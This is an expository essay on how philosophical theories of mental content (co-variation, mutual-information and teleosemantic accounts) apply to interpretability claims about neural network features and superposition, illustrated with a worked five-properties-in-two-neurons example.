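# What a Neural Network Feature Represents: Assigning Content to Superposed and Distributed Codes

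## Features, content and superposition

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. They often say that one part of a network represents positive sentiment, or that another represents a city or a bug in a program. Philosophers of mind have long debated what makes a state of a brain, or of any other system, represent one thing rather than another, and their theories apply directly to these claims.

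*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) describes the well-known "Golden Gate Bridge feature" in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, a direction in the model's internal activity that is claimed to represent the bridge. According to Anthropic's summary, the direction becomes active on English mentions of the bridge and on discussions of it in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that a direction for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would do the same. To distinguish these possibilities, Templeton and colleagues checked whether the strongest activity occurred only when the input involved the bridge, and it did. They also held the direction's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, and it answered that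 it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

This evidence supports the claim that the direction represents the bridge, but it doesn't settle what that claim means. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time when the direction is active, so the name fits only the strong activations. Someone who accepts this could equally conclude that the direction represents the bridge but often misrepresents the input, that it represents something broader and is usually accurate, or that weak activity represents nothing at all. More measurements of the same kind will not decide between these readings, because they differ over what it takes for a direction to represent the bridge.

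### Neurons, vectors and directions

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer uses learned weights to compute weighted sums of its inputs, adds a learned constant (a bias) to each sum, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each number in a layer's output is the activation of one neuron, and the full list for a given input is the layer's activation vector. If the layer has *d* neurons, this vector is a point in a *d*-dimensional space called the activation space, which is a plane when *d* is 2.

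A direction in activation space is a fixed mixture of neurons. Its reading is the dot product of the activation vector and the direction, found by multiplying each neuron's activation by the direction's entry for that neuron and adding the results. If the direction has length 1, the reading measures how far the activation vector extends along it. For example, the activation vector (3, 4) has a reading of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 along (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the activation vector, the reading is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

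A neuron in the next layer takes the dot product of its incoming weights with the activation vector before applying its bias and nonlinearity, so it can read a property stored along a direction in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to store properties as directions. In the paper's account, each property *i* has a direction *w*ᵢ, and a layer that represents several properties at once holds the sum *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …, where *x*ᵢ is the strength of property *i* on that input.

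Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Known exceptions include quantities that vary along curves in activation space and concepts that need several dimensions. A larger *x*ᵢ also does not always mean more of the property. It may for redness or loudness, but a bridge does not come in degrees. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that for entities, *x*ᵢ reflects how much evidence the input provides for the entity, or how salient the input makes it, for predicting the next word.

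### Two meanings of "feature"

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction in activation space and for what that direction picks out. Iwan Williams, in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, documents both uses within single papers. An influential 2020 paper on vision networks by Olah and colleagues describes features as "connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but also refers to neurons that recognise "dog related features", meaning parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also count curve detectors, which are parts of a network, as features.

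*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) acknowledges that "feature" is hard to define and considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second counts any property that humans can understand, but this excludes, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding network has discovered and chemists have not. Elhage et al. lean towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this definition is slightly circular.

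Williams proposes to clear up the confusion with the distinction between a representation's *vehicle* and its *content*, which philosophers already use for brains and maps. The lines on a map are the vehicle, and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle is the internal item that carries a content, such as a neuron's activity or a direction in activation space. A state's content is what the state is about, and so what would make it correct or incorrect. This report uses *feature direction* for a direction in its role as a vehicle, and *tracked property* for the property of the text, image or world that researchers say the direction stands for.

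Once vehicle and content are distinguished, the claim about the bridge can fail in two ways. The direction may be the wrong vehicle, because the network does not use it to process information about the bridge. Or the direction may be the right vehicle, but its content may be something other than the tracked property. Evidence against one half of the claim is not necessarily evidence against the other.

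### Distributed codes and superposition

Finding the vehicles of content would be easy if every neuron encoded one property and every property had its own neuron. Neuroscientists call this a local code. In a distributed code, many neurons encode each property, and each neuron helps encode many properties.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens (2022)* gives the example of a vision neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Neuroscientists call the same phenomenon mixed selectivity. A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough dimensions to represent each property separately. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe two properties stored on two neurons, one each, and then rotate the code by 45 degrees. Each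 neuron now responds to both properties, but the two directions are still at right angles, so a dot product along either one recovers its own property without interference from the other.

In superposition, a distributed code stores more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. This overlap causes interference, in which one stored property affects the reading of another. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition with two clauses. Each property's direction must overlap with that of some other property in the set, and a single decoder must recover every property's value to within a stated tolerance. The recovery clause is important because any number of overlapping directions can fit in a plane, even if the properties' values cannot be recovered. Counting the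 recoverable properties then shows whether they outnumber the neurons.

Superposition also has an older, weaker sense. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace it to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, for whom a code is superpositional if the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and B. They tested a vision network for this property. The sum of its activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball came close to its vector for a picture of both. Across ten such cases, the effect was significant in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels. This is evidence that the network sums representations, which superposition in the crowded sense presupposes, but it does not show how many properties share the space.

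Superposition works because most properties are *sparse*, meaning they are absent most of the time. The smallest example has two properties in a single neuron, which takes the value +1 for property A and −1 for property B. One ReLU applied to the neuron's value recovers A, and another applied to the negated value recovers B. The scheme fails only when both properties are present, because their contributions cancel and the neuron's value is zero, the same as when neither is present. If each property occurs independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*², which is a quarter of inputs when *p* is one half and one input in 400 when *p* is one twentieth. The nonlinearity is essential because, as Shi and colleagues calculate, the best purely linear readout accounts for only half of the variance in each property, however rare the two become.

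The modern study of superposition begins with the 2022 experiments of Elhage and colleagues, who point to related earlier work in compressed sensing and neuroscience. They trained small networks to compress a list of synthetic property values into fewer neurons and then restore the list through a ReLU, and they varied how often each value was zero. With five properties of unequal importance and two neurons, a network trained on data where values were rarely zero kept the two most important properties, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each value was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four properties as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon that the experimenters had not built in. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

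Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, state the conditions for superposition more exactly. The properties present at once must be far fewer than the neurons, the neurons far fewer than all the properties, and the properties far fewer than the patterns in which they can occur. In their model a property is either on or off, and the code succeeds on an input if the readers with a positive output are exactly those whose properties are present. They prove that when properties occur at random, well-spread directions succeed with high probability even if the number present is nearly proportional to the number of neurons *d* (the bound is of order *d*/log *n* for *n* properties). Success on every pattern is much harder, and even the most evenly spread directions they study achieve it only for about √*d* properties at once.

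The feature directions in a language model are not known in advance, as they are in a toy network, so researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained on the model's activation vectors. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, one for each *latent*, and a penalty during training pushes all but a few of them to zero on any given input. Its decoder holds one direction per latent and adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's number, to rebuild the original vector as closely as possible. This gives a *decomposition*, a way of dividing activation vectors into component directions, here drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label a latent by inspecting the inputs on which it is most active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied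 the method to a one-layer language model, and the same method applied to Claude 3 Sonnet produced the bridge direction. Different SAEs can yield different decompositions of the same activations.

### Five properties in two neurons

The pentagon example has five on/off properties, numbered 1 to 5, and two neurons, A and B, whose activations can be positive or negative. Each property has its own unit vector in the plane of the two activations, and the five vectors point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

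| Property | Angle | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |

The activation vector for an input is the sum of the directions of the properties present in it. Neuron A contributes to the directions of all five properties, and neuron B to four of them.

The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. For neighbours on the pentagon, including properties 1 and 5, that is cos 72° = 0.309, and for any other pair it is cos 144° = −0.809. Five directions in a plane must overlap somewhat, and no five directions of length 1 in a plane have a smaller total of squared overlaps than these, by a bound that Shi and colleagues review.

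Now add a reader for each property. It takes the dot product of its own direction with the activation vector, subtracts 0.309, and fires if the result is positive. (The figure 0.309 stands for the exact value of cos 72°, so that a neighbour on its own brings the result to exactly zero.)

If only property 1 is present, the activation vector is (1, 0). Reader 1 gets 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 and fires. Readers 2 and 5 get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and readers 3 and 4 get −0.809 − 0.309 = −1.118, so none of these four fires. Because the pentagon is symmetric, each of the other properties, when present alone, also makes only its own reader fire. When no property is present, every reader gets −0.309 and none fires.

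Suppose instead that properties 2 and 5 are present together. Their contributions to neuron B cancel:

(0.309, 0.951) + (0.309, −0.951) = (0.618, 0)

This is exactly 0.618 times direction 1. Reader 1 gets 0.618 − 0.309 = 0.309 and fires, although property 1 is absent. Readers 2 and 5 each get 0.191 − 0.309 = −0.118 and do not fire, although their properties are present. The table shows this case alongside two that are read correctly.

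| Properties present | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.691** | 0 | −1.118 | −1.118 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | **1.000** | **1.000** | −0.809 | −1.927 | −0.809 |
| 2 and 5 | **0.309** | −0.118 | −0.809 | −0.809 | −0.118 |

(Bold marks a reader that fires.)

Of the ten possible pairs, the five pairs of neighbours are read correctly. The other five are all misread in the way that 2 and 5 are, activating only the reader for the property between them.

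Subtracting a different number would not work either. Reader 1 must not fire when 2 and 5 are present, where its dot product is 0.618, so it must subtract at least 0.618. But it must fire when 1 and 3 are present, where its dot product is 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, so it must subtract less than 0.191. The exact test that Ivanitskiy and colleagues derive for such codes generalises this reasoning. For the pentagon, it guarantees correct reading of only one property at a time.

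This matters less when the properties are sparse. If each property occurs independently half of the time, the readers are wrong on exactly half of the 32 equally likely patterns, but if each occurs one time in twenty, they are wrong on about 1.1 per cent of inputs.

The two neurons hold more information than these readers extract. Properties 2 and 5 together produce a vector of length 0.618, and property 1 alone produces one of length 1, so a reader that also checked the length could tell the two cases apart. Only two of the 32 patterns, all five properties and none, share an activation vector, which is (0, 0). This holds because the properties are strictly on or off. If they came in degrees, property 1 at strength 0.618 would produce the same vector as properties 2 and 5 at full strength, and no reader could tell them apart.

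### Three demands on a theory of content

A theory of content should state what a given vehicle represents and what makes this so. It should therefore first **choose one content over its rivals**. The rivals to "the Golden Gate Bridge" include "a San Francisco landmark" and "text in which the words 'Golden Gate' are likely to come next". In the pentagon, activity along direction 1 could represent "property 1" or "property 1, or else 2 and 5 together".

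It should also **allow error**. If a state has a content, the state must be able to occur when that content does not hold of the case at hand, which philosophers call misrepresentation. The standard of correctness has to be independent of the state's actual occurrences, or else whatever triggers the state will count as correct. This rules out meeting the demand for a single content by joining every trigger into one long "or". Philosophers call the difficulty of excluding such contents the disjunction problem. Existing measures of evidence do not supply the standard. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can extract a property from the activations, and the highest is that a feature-based account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A direction could pass at every level without anyone having said which of its activations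 are mistakes.

Finally, content should **help explain behaviour**. One could in principle predict everything a network does from its weights and activations without mentioning bridges, so attributing content has to add something to that description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy (2025)* argues that the content is the external condition, relevant to the network's task, that makes sense of the causal chain from vehicle to vehicle and out to behaviour. For example, that the bridge direction represents the bridge would explain why the model can answer the same question about the bridge in English and in Greek, but only if later parts of the model use the direction. Because a direction could track the bridge perfectly and still play no part in any answer, Beckmann and Queloz treat the steering experiment as a different kind of evidence from the correlations.

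## Content as what a feature co-varies with

Apart from the steering experiment, the evidence about the bridge direction consists of correlations. Co-variation accounts of content hold that a state has its content because of what its occurrence is statistically or lawfully correlated with, so measuring the right correlation is enough to identify the content. Philosophers have revised this idea several times since 1981, mostly to explain how a state can misrepresent.

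### From certainty to mutual information

The modern debate starts with Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (Heemskerk 2024) quotes its central definition. A signal carries the information that a condition holds if the condition's probability is exactly 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge needle at "E" carries the information that the tank is empty only if, in the circumstances, the needle could not be there with fuel in the tank.

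Dretske's requirement that a signal make a fact certain is strict, but he had reasons for it. A fair coin toss generates one bit of information, and a signal that leaves any doubt about the result delivers less than that. With a lower threshold, information could also be lost along a chain of signals. If 95 per cent were enough, one signal could carry the information that a second had occurred, and the second that there was a fire, even though the first made the fire only about 90 per cent probable, which is below the threshold.

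The definition leaves no room for error, because a signal that makes a condition certain cannot occur without it. Almost nothing in nature meets the definition, as Artiga and Sebastián point out in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. In the pentagon, reader 1 fires when properties 2 and 5 are present without property 1, so its firing does not carry the information that property 1 is present. It would carry that information for a receiver who knew that 2 and 5 never occur together. Dretske tried to allow for error by requiring a perfect correlation only during a learning period, which fixed the content, and counting later exceptions as mistakes. But the same difficulty arises within the learning period, and a network in superposition has interference throughout its training.

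Later accounts replace certainty with a comparison. Their usual tool is mutual information, which Claude Shannon's theory of communication supplies. For a state *R* and a condition *S*, each of which can take several values, it is

*I*(*R*; *S*) = Σ *P*(*r*, *s*) log₂ [ *P*(*r*, *s*) / (*P*(*r*) *P*(*s*)) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of values *r* and *s*. The fraction compares how often the two values occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Mutual information is zero when *R* and *S* are independent, and it rises as each becomes a better guide to the other. It also equals *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R*|*S*), where the entropy *H*(*R*) measures in bits how uncertain *R* is, and *H*(*R*|*S*) measures the uncertainty that remains on average once *S* is known.

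Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, whether or not one of them caused it this time. In Artiga and Sebastián's restatement, *R* represents *S* if *S* makes *R* more probable than any other condition does, and *R* makes *S* more probable than any other representation does. A brain state that dogs trigger more reliably than wolves or fat cats do can therefore represent dogs. A state that responds to all mammals does not, even if dogs trigger it best, because the dog state makes the presence of a dog more probable. Usher's measure applies to a single pairing of state and condition, rather than averaging over all their values as the mutual information *I*(*R*; *S*) does. In Chris Eliasmith's version (2000), a neural response represents the set of events that is causally related to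 it and on which it statistically depends most across all stimulus conditions.

Both versions allow misrepresentation. If the dog state occurs in front of a fat cat, the state still means "dog" and is therefore wrong. Usher later maintained, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, that statistical relations can explain such errors without any appeal to what a state is for.

Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the limits of this room for error with the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator's brain state keeps it away from bees, and bees and droneflies each trigger the state 60 per cent of the time. If droneflies make up 60 per cent of these insects, most occurrences of the state are mistakes. Now suppose bees come to look slightly less like typical bees. Droneflies then trigger the state more reliably than bees do, so on Usher's account the state represents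 droneflies. But then it is hard to see why the predator would avoid them, since droneflies are good food. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that the account bases content on the wrong facts, since one could change what an animal represents by killing some of the insects around it.

Brian Skyrms (2010) defines the informational content of a signal as the whole change it makes to the probabilities of the possible states of the world, rather than as a single best condition. The entry for each state is log₂ of the ratio of the state's probability given the signal to its probability beforehand. For the pentagon, suppose each property is present on one input in twenty, independently of the others. When reader 1 fires, the probability of property 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.955, which is +4.26 bits. Properties 2 and 5 each rise to 0.097 (+0.96 bits), and properties 3 and 4 each fall to 0.005 (−3.37 bits).

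This describes interference well, since the smaller entries reflect how the overlapping directions affect the reading. But a list of probability changes is neither true nor false. Skyrms derives content that can be true by taking the set of states that the signal does not rule out. For reader 1, this set contains 11 of the 32 patterns of properties, including "2 and 5 alone". Since it includes every pattern on which the reader ever fires, the firing cannot be false. *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* defends a notion of content close to Skyrms's as a theory of natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. The notion may be better suited to natural meaning, because smoke without fire is unusual but does not count as an error.

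Heemskerk returns to a single best condition with a proposal called maxMI, on which a representation's content is the candidate item it has the highest mutual information with. For example, if a neuron's activity has more mutual information with the distance between a face's eyes than with the width of its mouth, the neuron represents the distance between the eyes. If several items tie, Heemskerk includes them all in the state's "content profile". Heemskerk presents maxMI as the theory neuroscientists already use implicitly when they search for the stimulus that best accounts for a cell's firing, and limits it to fairly low-level perceptual states.

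Heemskerk adds three restrictions on which items can compete. Later parts of the system must be able to use the differences between the representation's values, and the senses must be able to distinguish the values of the external item. The item must also be relevant to the subsystem's function in the philosopher Robert Cummins's sense, where a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. As with Usher, a state is in error when it occurs without its best-matched condition. Heemskerk also treats misrepresentation as a result of dysfunction, in which a part fails to make its contribution.

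### The disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor set out the main difficulty for all co-variation theories of content in *Psychosemantics* (1987). His argument starts with a mental state that horses reliably cause and that we would like to say means "horse".

1. A state means whatever condition it reliably co-varies with.
2. Horses reliably cause the state, but so do cows on dark nights.
3. The state therefore co-varies more closely with "horse or cow on a dark night" than with "horse".
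4. So the state means "horse or cow on a dark night".
5. When a cow on a dark night causes the state, the state is then true.
6. The same reasoning applies to any other cause, so the state is never false.

Since states with content can misrepresent, something in the argument must be wrong. Step 2 is an ordinary fact about perception, and the later steps follow once we allow the disjunction as a candidate. A defender of co-variation must therefore amend step 1 or find a reason to exclude the disjunction.

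Fodor amended step 1. On his view, the link from cows to the state depends on the link from horses to the state, but not vice versa. He calls this relation asymmetric dependence. Cows on dark nights cause the state only because they look like horses. If horses did not cause it, these cows would not either, but if better lighting stopped the cows from causing it, horses still would. The state therefore means "horse", and a cow that causes it produces an error. This account works however frequent the errors are, because it does not depend on how often each animal causes the state.

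The main objection is that nothing seems to explain the asymmetry except the content it is supposed to explain. Saying that cows trigger the state because we mistake them for horses presupposes that the state already means "horse". In purely physical terms, two kinds of animal cause the same state by two routes, and it is not obvious why one route should depend on the other. Fodor was willing to leave the asymmetry unexplained because he held that a sufficient condition for content need only be true.

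We can test for this dependence directly in a network, and the result supports the objection. Reader 1's dot product is 1 for property 1 alone and 0.618 for properties 2 and 5 together. If it subtracted 0.7 instead of 0.309, it would still fire for property 1 but not for the pair. If it subtracted more than 1, it would fire for neither. No such change makes it fire for the pair but not for property 1 alone, so the pair's link seems to depend on property 1's link, as Fodor requires. But if we change the earlier layer so that it no longer writes property 1 into the two neurons, properties 2 and 5 still sum to a vector along direction 1, and the reader still fires for them. The asymmetric dependence therefore appears when we change the reader but not when we change the layer before it. Fodor's account needs a reason to prefer one kind of change, and the physics of the network does not provide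 one.

### The information in the five-property example

The pentagon example also shows how the mutual-information accounts assign content when properties share neurons. Each property is again present independently with probability 0.05, and the state whose content we want to determine is reader 1's firing.

If property 1 is present, reader 1 fires when neither property 3 nor property 4 is present to suppress it, which has probability 0.9025. It also fires when exactly one of them is present and at least one of properties 2 and 5 offsets it, which adds 0.0093, for a total of 0.912. If property 1 is absent, the reader fires only when 2 and 5 are both present and 3 and 4 are both absent, which has probability 0.0023. Overall, it fires on 0.05 × 0.912 + 0.95 × 0.0023 = 0.0477 of inputs, or about 4.8 per cent, and property 1 is present in 95.5 per cent of these.

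The entropy of the reader's state is 0.277 bits. Knowing whether property 1 is present reduces it to 0.043 bits on average, so the reader carries 0.233 bits about property 1. A perfect detector of property 1 would carry 0.286 bits. The table compares some rival conditions.

| Candidate condition | Share of all inputs | Share of reader 1's firings | Information carried (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties 2 and 5 together | 0.25% | 4.8% | 0.009 |
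| Property 1 | 5% | 95.5% | 0.233 |
| Property 1, or else 2 and 5 together | 5.2% | 100% | 0.254 |
| The exact condition under which reader 1 fires | 4.8% | 100% | 0.277 |

The plain disjunction has higher mutual information with *R* than property 1 does, and the exact firing condition has higher still. This does not depend on the numbers chosen. Mutual information with *R* cannot exceed *H*(*R*), and the exact condition under which *R* occurs always reaches that maximum, because it leaves no uncertainty about *R*. If any condition can be a candidate for the content, maximising information selects the full list of triggers, or something at least as detailed. The state is then never wrong, as in Fodor's argument.

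The content assigned to a feature therefore depends on which conditions count as candidates. Excluding conditions that contain "or" is the obvious restriction, but it has two problems. Whether a condition contains "or" depends on the vocabulary we use to describe it, and the restriction would also rule out contents that some states plausibly have. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of metamers, mixtures of light with different spectra that produce identical responses in the eye's three types of cone cell. A brain state that two such mixtures both produce seems to represent that one or the other is present, and its activity in response to the less common mixture is not an error.

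Robert Rupert's version (1999) admits only natural kinds, roughly the kinds that a successful science would recognise. This may work for "horse", but it suits a language model less well, because researchers report feature directions for bugs in code and for a particular bridge. Heemskerk's requirement that the senses can discriminate the candidates does not help with the pentagon either, because the exact firing condition is what the reader discriminates.

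One option is to restrict the candidates for a feature's content to properties that vary independently of one another. This restriction looks principled and doesn't appeal to functions. The five properties in the example meet it, but the disjunction is excluded because it doesn't vary independently of properties 1, 2 and 5. Property 1 is then clearly the best candidate. But the restriction works here because the example conveniently has independent properties. In real text, mentions of the bridge, San Francisco and fog tend to occur together, so there is no ready list of such properties.

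The content that the account assigns also changes with the data. Suppose that properties 2 and 5 always occur together, on one input in ten, and that every weight in the network stays the same. The pair then counts as one independent property, and reader 1 carries 0.28 bits about it but only 0.12 bits about property 1. A defender of the account could say that only the statistics of the training data count, but would then face the dronefly problem again and have to explain why those statistics fix the content when the network is used on other text.

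Heemskerk's remaining restriction is more promising. If the reader's contribution to the network is to help report property 1, the disjunction is not a candidate, because accurate reports of the disjunction would not serve that task. The restriction can be justified, since content is supposed to help explain what the system does. But then the reader's role has excluded the rival with more mutual information, and co-variation only determines which of the remaining conditions is the content.

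A related problem is determining which stage of the causal chain a state represents. Artiga and Sebastián point out that brain activity thought to represent faces depends on earlier activity in the visual system, and will usually correlate more closely with that activity than with faces. By a theorem of information theory, if a condition affects a state only through some intermediate stage, the state cannot carry more information about the condition than about the stage. The bridge can affect a language model only through the text in its input, so the bridge direction must carry at least as much information about strings of text as about the bridge. To select the bridge, an account must exclude the text from the candidates. Eliasmith tried to exclude intermediate stages by requiring that no internal computation links the state to what it represents. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this rules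 out brain states representing other brain states, which some do. The requirement also leaves light and face-like surfaces as candidates. They suggest appealing to function here too, but doubt that information would then contribute much to determining content.

### What probes and top-activating examples measure

Standard interpretability tools measure co-variation, so they have these problems too. A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between the activations and the property.

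Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply informational theories of content to probing results. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues (2022) trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules. Probes given only the model's activations predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if representing is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

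They also raise a doubt about this kind of evidence. The activations might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might learn the rules of Othello and compute the board from that list. This could easily happen with the pentagon, where almost every pattern of properties has its own activation vector. A sufficiently flexible probe could recover nearly all of the 0.286 bits about property 1 from the two neurons. It could recover "2 and 5 together" just as well, or "an odd number of properties is present", which none of the five readers computes. High mutual information with the whole activation vector therefore barely narrows down the content.

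Control tasks measure how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. Belinkov describes how Hewitt and Liang (2019) replaced the true labels with random ones, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tended to be selective, but non-linear probes were often accurate on both tasks, so their accuracy on the real task was weaker evidence about the model. Researchers also train probes on networks with random weights, and these probes can also reach substantial accuracy.

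A high selectivity score is good evidence that the property is easy to read off the activations. It does not rule out other contents that vary with the property in the probe's data, because the score is measured only against random labels. It also does not show that the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which a linguistic property was the same in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activations.

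Lists of top-activating examples, the usual basis for labelling latents, measure co-variation over a much narrower range, because they estimate how probable a property is only when activity is extremely strong. In the pentagon, reader 1's dot product is at least 1 on about 95 per cent of the inputs that make it fire, and property 1 is present in all of these. A list drawn from them would suggest a perfect detector, because the false firings occur at 0.618. A list drawn from the very top of the range would mislead in a different way. The dot product reaches its maximum of 1.618 only when properties 1, 2 and 5 are present and the other two are absent. This happens on about 113 inputs in a million, so the hundred strongest examples from a million inputs would probably all be of this kind. A careful researcher could then label the reader "1 together with 2 and 5", although property 1 is usually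 the only property present when the reader fires. Examples sampled from the whole range of activity would correct this label, but they would also include the false firings, so the researcher would have to choose between "property 1, with some errors" and the disjunction.

### Agreement between models

If separately trained models arrive at similar activations, the agreement might reveal what the activations are about. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) argues that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even between vision and language models, because they approach a shared model of the reality behind the data.

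Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that comparing which inputs each model treats as similar cannot fix content. Such comparisons do not determine why an activation represents one condition rather than another, or which activations are errors, so the disjunction problem remains. The pentagon example supports their objection. Rotating the whole arrangement, including the readers, by any angle preserves every dot product between two activation vectors. The original and rotated networks therefore agree perfectly, but both have a reader that fires for properties 2 and 5 when property 1 is absent. Their agreement gives no reason to think that the reader represents "property 1" rather than the disjunction.

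Some of the reported agreement between models may be spurious. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the activations are unrelated. For one family of scores, the level expected by chance grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs. Depth also raises the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and the best match improves by chance as the number of layer pairs grows.

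To correct for chance similarity, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model so that they no longer corresponded to those of the other, recomputed the score many times, and counted only similarity above the range of these shuffled scores. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and their captions. On a widely used score that compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. On scores that compare only which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, the correlation hardly changed, and on one it stayed near 0.85. So the models seem to converge on which inputs belong close together, but not on the overall geometry.

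This work's result concerns similarity between two sets of activations. Landau and Keren go beyond it when they describe the work as a proof that larger models have more chance correlations between activations and target properties. Still, searching a larger dictionary of latents for the one that best matches a given property will turn up a better match by chance. Shuffling the property's labels and repeating the whole search would show how good a match to expect by chance.

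### Detectors and representations

Even a perfect correlation with a well-chosen condition may not make a state a representation. William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a state which only responds reliably to some condition, and so triggers something else, is a detector or relay, not yet a representation. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge. The pin co-varies with the trigger almost perfectly and sits between trigger and cartridge by design, but no one explains how the gun works by saying that the pin represents the trigger. For Ramsey, to call a state a representation one must show that the system uses it as one, and identifying what causes the state does not show this.

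Artiga and Sebastián reach a similar conclusion by arguing that every state with causes carries information about them, so carrying information cannot distinguish representations from everything else. Reader 1 would carry the same 0.233 bits about property 1 if nothing in the network received its output. Heemskerk's maxMI departs from pure co-variation because it counts only differences that later parts of the system can use. Dretske also departed from it later, holding that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

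## Content as what a feature's consumers need to be true

Hearts are for pumping blood, not for making a thumping sound, even though doctors find the sound useful. The usual explanation is historical. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts kept their owners alive by pumping blood, and the thumping didn't help. An item's *selected function* is the effect that explains why a selection or learning process kept items of its kind. Dretske's later theory of content and its main rivals, which philosophers group together as *teleosemantics*, all rely on functions of this sort.

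An item can fail to perform the function it was selected for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it no longer can. Functions in Cummins's sense, which Heemskerk uses, depend on what a part contributes to the present system, so they leave less room for failure. To allow for error, a theory of content needs a standard that doesn't depend on what the item does now, and a history of selection supplies one. Most teleosemantic theories hold that learning, as well as natural selection, can give an item a function. It is a further question whether they should say the same of gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in training.

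### Producers, consumers and Normal conditions

Ruth Millikan's theory, first set out in 1984, is the best-known consumer-function account. In her theory, every representation has a *producer*, which makes it, and one or more *consumers*, which respond to it, and selection or learning must have shaped them to work together. For example, a honeybee that finds nectar performs a waggle dance in the hive. The dancer is the producer, and the bees that follow the dance and fly out are the consumers. Within a single animal, the producer might be the visual system and the consumer the system that controls the limbs.

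To work out what a dance represents, Millikan starts from the consumers' function, which is to collect nectar. She then asks what relation between dances and the world explains the success of the past flights that helped preserve this way of responding to dances. The bees flew in a direction and for a distance that depended on the angle and length of the dancer's waggle run, and they found nectar because there was nectar at the place they reached. A *mapping rule* therefore pairs each possible dance with a location, and the content of the dance is that there is nectar there. Millikan calls the conditions in such an explanation *Normal*, capitalized to mark them as the conditions of past success, which may not be the usual ones.

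Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, puts the idea in a general form. Suppose a consumer whose function is to achieve an end *E* responds to a state *R* with behaviour *B*. Then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures *B* achieves *E*, which defines the content of *R* without reference to *R*'s causes.

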